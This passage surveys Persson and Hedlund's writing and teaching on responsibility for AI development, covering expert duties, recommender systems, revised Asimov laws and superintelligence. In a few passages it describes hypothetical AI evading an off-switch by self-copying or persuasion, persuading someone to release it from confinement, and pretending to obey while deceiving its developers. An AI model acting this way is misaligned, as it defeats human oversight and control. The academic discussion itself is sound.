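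The reply shows what others owe her but gives her no means of making them provide it. The annual meeting controls both the board's duties and its powers, so it can remove the inconsistency by changing either. But in the police case, the people who say residents should take responsibility may have no power over the company. If the resident has neither influence nor ability, "ought implies can" means she doesn't yet have the responsibility that was supposed to justify giving her both. So the argument must start from an independent reason for including her, such as equality or her vulnerability. Persson and Hedlund make the same point about ability, requiring independent moral reasons for increasing someone's responsibility. But those reasons might equally support a right to take part, which would give her influence without obliging her to use it.

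"Can implies ought" applies only where people agree on what should be done. Almost everyone can agree that AI should develop in a desirable direction, but the company might take that to mean a more accurate program and the resident, no program. Persson and Hedlund concede that responsibility may need more specific goals to be effective.

### A course for people who work with AI

Persson and Hedlund also discussed these questions for a wider public in *Artificial Intelligence: Ethics & Societal Challenges*, a free online course they taught with the psychologist Lena Lindström. The Swedish government had commissioned Lund University to produce a series of such courses to make the country competitive in AI. This one was mainly for people who had not specialised in AI at university but had to deal with it at work. Coursera lists four modules, each taking about a week of part-time study.

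The course covers algorithmic bias, surveillance, democracy, artificial consciousness, responsibility and the control of intelligent machines. In the 2021 paper, Persson and Hedlund wrote that speculating about whether AI will prove beneficial or dangerous was not "particularly fruitful", but their teaching goes further into the dangers. In their February 2022 slides, *AI: Ethical and Societal Challenges*, they describe general intelligence as humanity's "only superpower" and ask whether people should give that advantage away by building machines with more of it.

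They find problems with each of the usual answers. Such machines may be a long way off, but nobody knows how long they will take to arrive, and law and ethics usually develop more slowly than technology. A machine might get round an off-switch by copying itself or persuading its operators not to use it. Confining the machine makes it less useful, and it might still persuade someone to release it. Giving it human values requires deciding how to do so and whose values to choose, and a system that learns may later change them.

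The course went online on 27 September 2021. In *Some challenges in connection with the construction of a Massive Open Online Course*, Persson, Hedlund and colleagues (2021) describe the difficulties of making it. Courses on Coursera had averaged more than 18,000 students each, too many for teachers to examine individually, and the subject did not suit questions with simple answers. So the team asked students to write three to ten sentences on the most important thing they had learned from each lesson, and to assess one another's work.

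The teachers would never meet these students, could only guess at their backgrounds, and could not see when an explanation had failed. They began with familiar things such as Google searches and kept the videos short enough to watch during a break at work. They chose topics from their own research to avoid covering a huge field superficially. They had to write every lecture word for word and read it from a prompter while appearing to speak spontaneously. At first, a 15-minute video could take a full working day to record. Because lessons about AI soon go out of date, they suggest making videos in separate modules and putting the material that will date fastest in the readings. Lund already had a checklist and teaching manuals from an earlier set of online courses, but the team discovered them only when the course was almost finished.

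## What AI experts and developers owe, 2022–2025

Persson and Hedlund argued in 2021 that people who work with AI have more responsibility for its direction than people who do not. In their next joint paper, *Expert responsibility in AI development*, published online in 2022 and in print in 2024, they examine how far that responsibility extends. They use "AI expert" to mean someone with first-hand technical knowledge of AI, such as a researcher, programmer or engineer.

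According to the paper's statement of contributions, Hedlund supplied the political and social science theory and did most of the writing, while Persson supplied the ethical and philosophical theory and wrote part of the text. They developed the ideas in discussion and say they contributed equally to them.

### Why experts have a special duty

Hedlund and Persson need to define a desirable direction for AI, but they do not want to impose present values on people who may come to hold different ones. They choose safety and democracy. Safety means the survival of sentient biological life, human and non-human, so that somebody will be there to value anything. Democracy means that citizens have equal rights and real opportunities to decide common matters, so that future people can choose their own values.

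The word "biological" fits badly with Persson's 2012 view that a sentient robot would count morally whatever it was made of. Democracy is not a neutral choice either, because someone would already have made that choice for future people who preferred another system. Hedlund and Persson could reply that only a democracy lets people change their minds.

They assign forward-looking responsibility on two grounds, capacity and position. Capacity is the ability to bring about a good outcome, and position is being in the right place to do so, like a bystander who sees someone fall and get hurt. Responsibility requires influence, as in the 2021 paper, but a person can have a duty to deal with a problem they did not cause.

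AI experts have the capacity because they know how the technology works and can build it. Many also have the position. Some advise governments. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, for example, had 52 members, most of them technical experts. Advisers influence decisions they do not make, even by choosing which facts to present. Other experts influence society through what they build, because design affects how people behave, as a speed bump makes drivers slow down.

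Hedlund and Persson start their account of what experts owe from the philosopher Heather Douglas's argument that scientists are responsible for the foreseeable consequences of being wrong. Suppose scientists must advise the public on face masks in a pandemic before the evidence is clear. They might recommend masks that turn out to be useless, or dismiss masks that would have worked. They should weigh the harm of each error before they give advice, and nobody else is as well placed to do so.

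Hedlund and Persson extend this duty to programmers and engineers, whose specialised knowledge gives them a similar advantage over everyone else. They also extend it to harm caused by a system that does exactly what its designers wanted. Here they use the distinction between recklessness and negligence. A reckless person knowingly exposes others to an unjustified risk, while a negligent person does not know about the risk but should have. Neither fault requires a malfunction, so an engineer can be negligent even when a product works as intended.

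Douglas could say that scientists are the best judges of the uncertainty in their own claims, but this argument is weaker when extended to AI experts. A programmer may be the best judge of what an algorithm will do, while a political scientist may know more about how millions of people will react to it. Hedlund and Persson respond by adding a duty for experts to learn enough about society to understand where their technology will operate.

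### A recommender that works as intended

Their main example is the recommender algorithm, which selects what people see on social media based on what they have liked or shared. Its purpose is to keep them on the platform and sell advertisements. Search engines adapt to their users too. Someone who distrusts vaccines may search for "vaccination" and get results that discourage it, which suits that user but may be bad for public health. Hedlund and Persson fear that people who seldom meet opposing opinions will think everybody agrees with them, and may then lose the tolerance and common ground that democratic debate needs.

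A single programmer may not have the overview to foresee how her work will affect safety and democracy, but Hedlund and Persson think she can have a duty to acquire that overview. They ask experts to make a reasonable effort to foresee such effects, beyond what the law and their managers require. They also suspect that some side effects go unnoticed because companies treat them as someone else's problem and give employees no reason to look. They do not try to settle how much an employee should sacrifice for the common good, which is the hardest question for a programmer who might lose her job.

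A study Twitter commissioned of its own algorithm found that ranked timelines amplified political content compared with chronological ones, and amplified the right more than the left. Hedlund and Persson credit the company with taking forward-looking responsibility because it looked for harm and published the result. But the study measured what the algorithm promoted, not whether users ended up with separate pictures of the world, so it supports Hedlund and Persson's main example only indirectly.

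The other case is Frances Haugen, a computer scientist and former product manager at Facebook. In 2021 she told the US Senate and the European Parliament that Facebook's leaders knew their system amplified division and had misled the public about it. Hedlund and Persson regard her disclosure as an example of an expert taking responsibility. They add that leaders who hide what they know about such harm have an even greater responsibility for it. They use the testimony only as an illustration and do not assume it is true.

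### Many hands and one profession

Many people shape a recommender system. Programmers, some of them freelancers, write separate pieces of code, managers tell them what to write, and investors and users press the company for what they want. This creates the problem of many hands, in which a group seems responsible for an outcome although no single member meets the conditions for responsibility. If nobody feels responsible beforehand, the harm may go unprevented.

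Hedlund and Persson, drawing on the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, accept that some groups can be responsible as groups. States, companies and universities have procedures for making decisions that count as the whole group's. A profession is also a promising candidate, because people choose to join it and take on its standards when they do. So Hedlund and Persson tentatively treat AI experts as a professional collective. Together these experts know much more than any one of them, so they can probably foresee harm that an individual would miss, and if they can, they have a duty to avoid it.

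It is doubtful that AI experts form a profession in this sense, since anyone can write machine-learning code, whereas a nurse needs a licence that an authority can withdraw. The idea of collective knowledge is a bigger problem. Van de Poel defines it as what would become known if every member effectively shared what they knew with all the others. But experts at rival companies keep secrets from one another, so the profession could count as able to foresee a harm that no actual person had enough information to foresee. Hedlund and Persson point to the rapidly growing number of AI experts as a reason to expect more from them, but sharing knowledge is also harder in a larger group. Their argument gives AI experts a good reason to organise themselves as a profession, but it is less convincing as an argument that they already are one.

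### Who judges and who decides

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an expert could have foreseen a side effect. Hedlund and Persson concede that laypeople may have to take the expert's word, and they are uncomfortable with letting someone escape responsibility by pleading ignorance. Their proposed duty to investigate helps a little, because it is easier to check whether a team looked for side effects than whether it would have found them. Independent experts could do the checking, but laypeople would then have to trust those experts instead. Hedlund and Persson do not propose such an arrangement.

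The paper concludes that experts should try to foresee harmful side effects, explain how their technology works, and warn politicians and the public, even if no employer has asked them to. It also concludes that they should not choose society's values, either individually or as a profession. Hedlund and Persson therefore have reservations about "ethics by design", the proposal to build moral values into the technology itself. They accept that all technology influences behaviour, and that it is better to do so well than badly. But they worry that programmers would end up deciding what "well" means, which they think is a matter for public debate.

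It is difficult to warn people without making value judgements. Nobody can look for every possible side effect, so an expert has to decide which ones matter. A programmer who reports that a recommender system is damaging democracy has already judged what damages it. Naming safety and democracy as the aims reduces this discretion but does not remove it, because people who value both can still disagree about whether a search engine should rank false claims about vaccines lower.

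Warnings also give experts more influence, because politicians first hear of a problem in the experts' terms. In *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation*, Hedlund (2022) asks whether responsibility brings burdens or assets to those who receive it. For AI experts it seems to bring both. Some evidence suggests that they already have a large share of the public debate in Sweden. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), which cites the 2022 paper, examined opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers. Its preliminary findings supported the idea that a largely academic elite outside party politics was leading the debate about AI while politicians were relatively silent.

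### Asimov's laws as duties for developers

In 1942 the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots three laws, built into their brains, and he later added a "Zeroth Law" that takes priority over the others. Politicians have sometimes used the laws as a model. South Korea planned a robot ethics charter in 2007 that was meant to reflect them, and a draft report in the European Parliament recommended them as guiding principles in 2016. South Korea's revised charter of 2018 does not mention the laws, and the European proposal disappeared after heavy criticism.

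Asimov's stories show how ambiguous his laws of robotics are when robots have to follow them. In *Who Should Obey Asimov's Laws of Robotics?* (2024), Hedlund and Persson ask whether the laws would work better for the people who make and use AI. They argue that present robots cannot be responsible because they do not understand what they are doing. Developers do understand, but they cannot fully predict or control a system that learns. Hedlund and Persson therefore consider supervision, a weaker condition proposed by other philosophers, under which a developer who trains and maintains a system can be responsible for what it does, roughly as a parent is for a small child.

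| Law | What Asimov's robots must do | What developers must ensure in the revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroth | Avoid harming humanity or letting it come to harm | The algorithm does neither |
| First | Avoid injuring a human or letting one come to harm | The algorithm does neither |
| Second | Obey humans, except where this conflicts with the First Law | It obeys *authorised* humans, with the same exception |
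| Third | Protect itself, except where this conflicts with the First or Second Law | It protects itself *as its developer intended it to be*, with the same exceptions |

Hedlund and Persson test these duties on the recommender. If damage to democracy harms humanity, the Zeroth Law requires a developer to stop giving different results to people who make the same search. Some users will be worse off without personalised results, which may count as harm under the First Law, but the Zeroth Law takes priority. Hedlund and Persson compare personalised results to Asimov's story "Liar", in which a telepathic robot tells people what they want to hear and hurts them more than the truth would have.

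The Second Law needed revision because Asimov did not specify whose orders count. A learning algorithm adapts to its users, which is a kind of obedience, and some users are malicious. The First Law already forbids carrying out harmful orders, but hackers are good at hiding their actions, and the harm may not be obvious in time. Hedlund and Persson therefore limit obedience to authorised humans, meaning people who use the system as intended, and leave developers to work out how to recognise them. They revised the Third Law because an algorithm might learn from its users to promote, say, the view that some groups of people are inferior, and it should not then protect that changed version of itself.

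These revisions are hard to reconcile with the 2022 paper. The developer's intentions now determine whose orders count and which version of the system to protect, and the developer must judge what harms humanity. Even if search results must be identical, someone has to decide which comes first. Hedlund and Persson have legislation in mind, so a parliament could settle some of these questions, but their wording leaves them to the developer. They also use "developer" for anyone involved in designing, developing or providing a system. This keeps the laws short, but it hides the problem of many hands, which they treated as a central difficulty two years earlier.

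### Three kinds of superintelligence

Hedlund and Persson then apply the revised laws to superintelligent AI, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field. They begin with a machine that does not understand what it does, like the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI that turns everything it can into paperclips. The developer's duty is the same in principle as now, but far larger in practice, since a slightly ambiguous instruction could be disastrous.

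Next they imagine an AI that behaves as if it understood. It is still not a moral agent, but it might fool its developer into handing over responsibility, or pretend to obey while doing something else. Finally they imagine a conscious AI that really does understand. It could be responsible for its own actions, and its consciousness might have emerged without anyone intending it, as its improvement accelerated beyond what its developer could follow.

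They conclude that the laws work fairly well for present-day recommenders, less well for an AI that seems to understand, and badly for a conscious one. But their reason for the last verdict is that the AI improves so fast that its developer loses track of it, which has little to do with consciousness. An unconscious paperclip machine could improve just as fast. If so, the first scenario is as serious a problem for the laws as the third.

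Hedlund and Persson suggest adding a precautionary principle that could limit or ban risky applications. That goes further than Persson's 2016 version, which called only for extra care. They admit that precaution is difficult with systems that learn in unforeseeable ways. They also consider sharing responsibility with the AI, but this would bring back the problem of many hands, and the AI would be far more intelligent than the humans and might deceive them. Their remaining hope is value alignment, the effort to give AI systems human values, which they say researchers must complete before superintelligence arrives.

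The chapter does not discuss what people would owe a conscious AI. If the AI had feelings, then under Persson's sentientism its developer would have duties to it as well as responsibility for it. The rewritten laws protect only humans, so they also leave out the other animals whose survival was part of safety in the 2022 paper.

### The trolley problem

A second paper from 2024, *The Trolley Problem and Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics*, concerns a conflict within the First Law. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. A robot at the switch would injure a human if it acted and let humans come to harm if it did not, and the First Law forbids both. Hedlund and Persson (2024) discuss four solutions that Asimov used, explicitly or implicitly, and find that all four would solve the problem, though with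 different implications for other dilemmas in robot ethics. They conclude that the trolley problem is no reason to give up the law, since people urgently need ways to live safely with robots.

They also recommend that anyone who uses the law discard its "active clause". Their abstract contrasts this with a passive clause but defines neither, and the two possible readings have opposite results. If the active clause is the ban on injuring people, a robot without it could kill one person to save five. If it is the requirement to prevent harm, a robot without it would leave the trolley alone and could also let someone drown.

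### What people in the field think

In the last of these studies, *Distribution of responsibility for AI development*, Hedlund and Persson (2025) asked people with influence over AI development how to distribute responsibility for making it safe and democratic. They interviewed people at research institutions, private companies, think tanks, consultancies, parliaments and non-governmental organisations, a broader group than the technical experts of the 2022 paper. The respondents' opinions differed, but influence emerged as an important basis for assigning responsibility. Several respondents also thought of responsibility in terms of the concrete measures it would involve.

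The finding about influence supports only part of Persson and Hedlund's argument. If responsibility follows influence, most of it goes to those who are already powerful. But in 2021 the two had also argued that people who are given responsibility must get matching influence. Such interviews are good at showing how people reason, but they cannot show how common a view is, and people with influence over AI are not a representative sample of those it affects.

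In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a later and larger survey, 272 experts rated how responsible different actors were for addressing 24 risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. Developers of general-purpose AI received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and the experts thought that those who govern AI shared this high responsibility. One expert argued that developers are responsible because they decide on the design and default settings, which resembles Hedlund and Persson's appeal to capacity. The ratings apply to developers as a category, so they do not show how much an individual programmer owes.

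Programmers have sometimes taken a narrower view of their responsibility. In the interviews for *This is Just a Prototype*, developers in startup-like environments felt most responsible for finding bugs and meeting project goals. They had ethical concerns too, but considered them irrelevant during development. More encouragingly, a 2025 study of AI developers' professional identity, which uses the ideas of the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, found that developers do feel responsible for more than their role. But they lack a strong community that could examine their choices, and their workplaces often make it hard to act on their convictions. This is a problem for the 2022 paper, which relies on such a community. It also makes the interest in concrete measures among Hedlund and Persson's respondents seem sensible, since a developer who feels responsible still needs time to test for side effects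 and someone to report them to.

Two hypothetical cases, neither of them Persson's, show where these duties are clear and where they are not. In the first, employees of several AI companies publish a letter asking their government to help slow the automation of AI research. They would largely be fulfilling the duties described in the 2022 paper by using their position to warn others and leaving the decision to the government. In the second, a company dismisses a safety researcher who has told an outside evaluator about a risk. The company says the researcher broke its confidentiality rules, while the researcher says that warning the evaluator was part of the job. Hedlund and Persson's theory favours informing outsiders about possible harm, but it gives no rule for when that duty overrides an employer's confidentiality.
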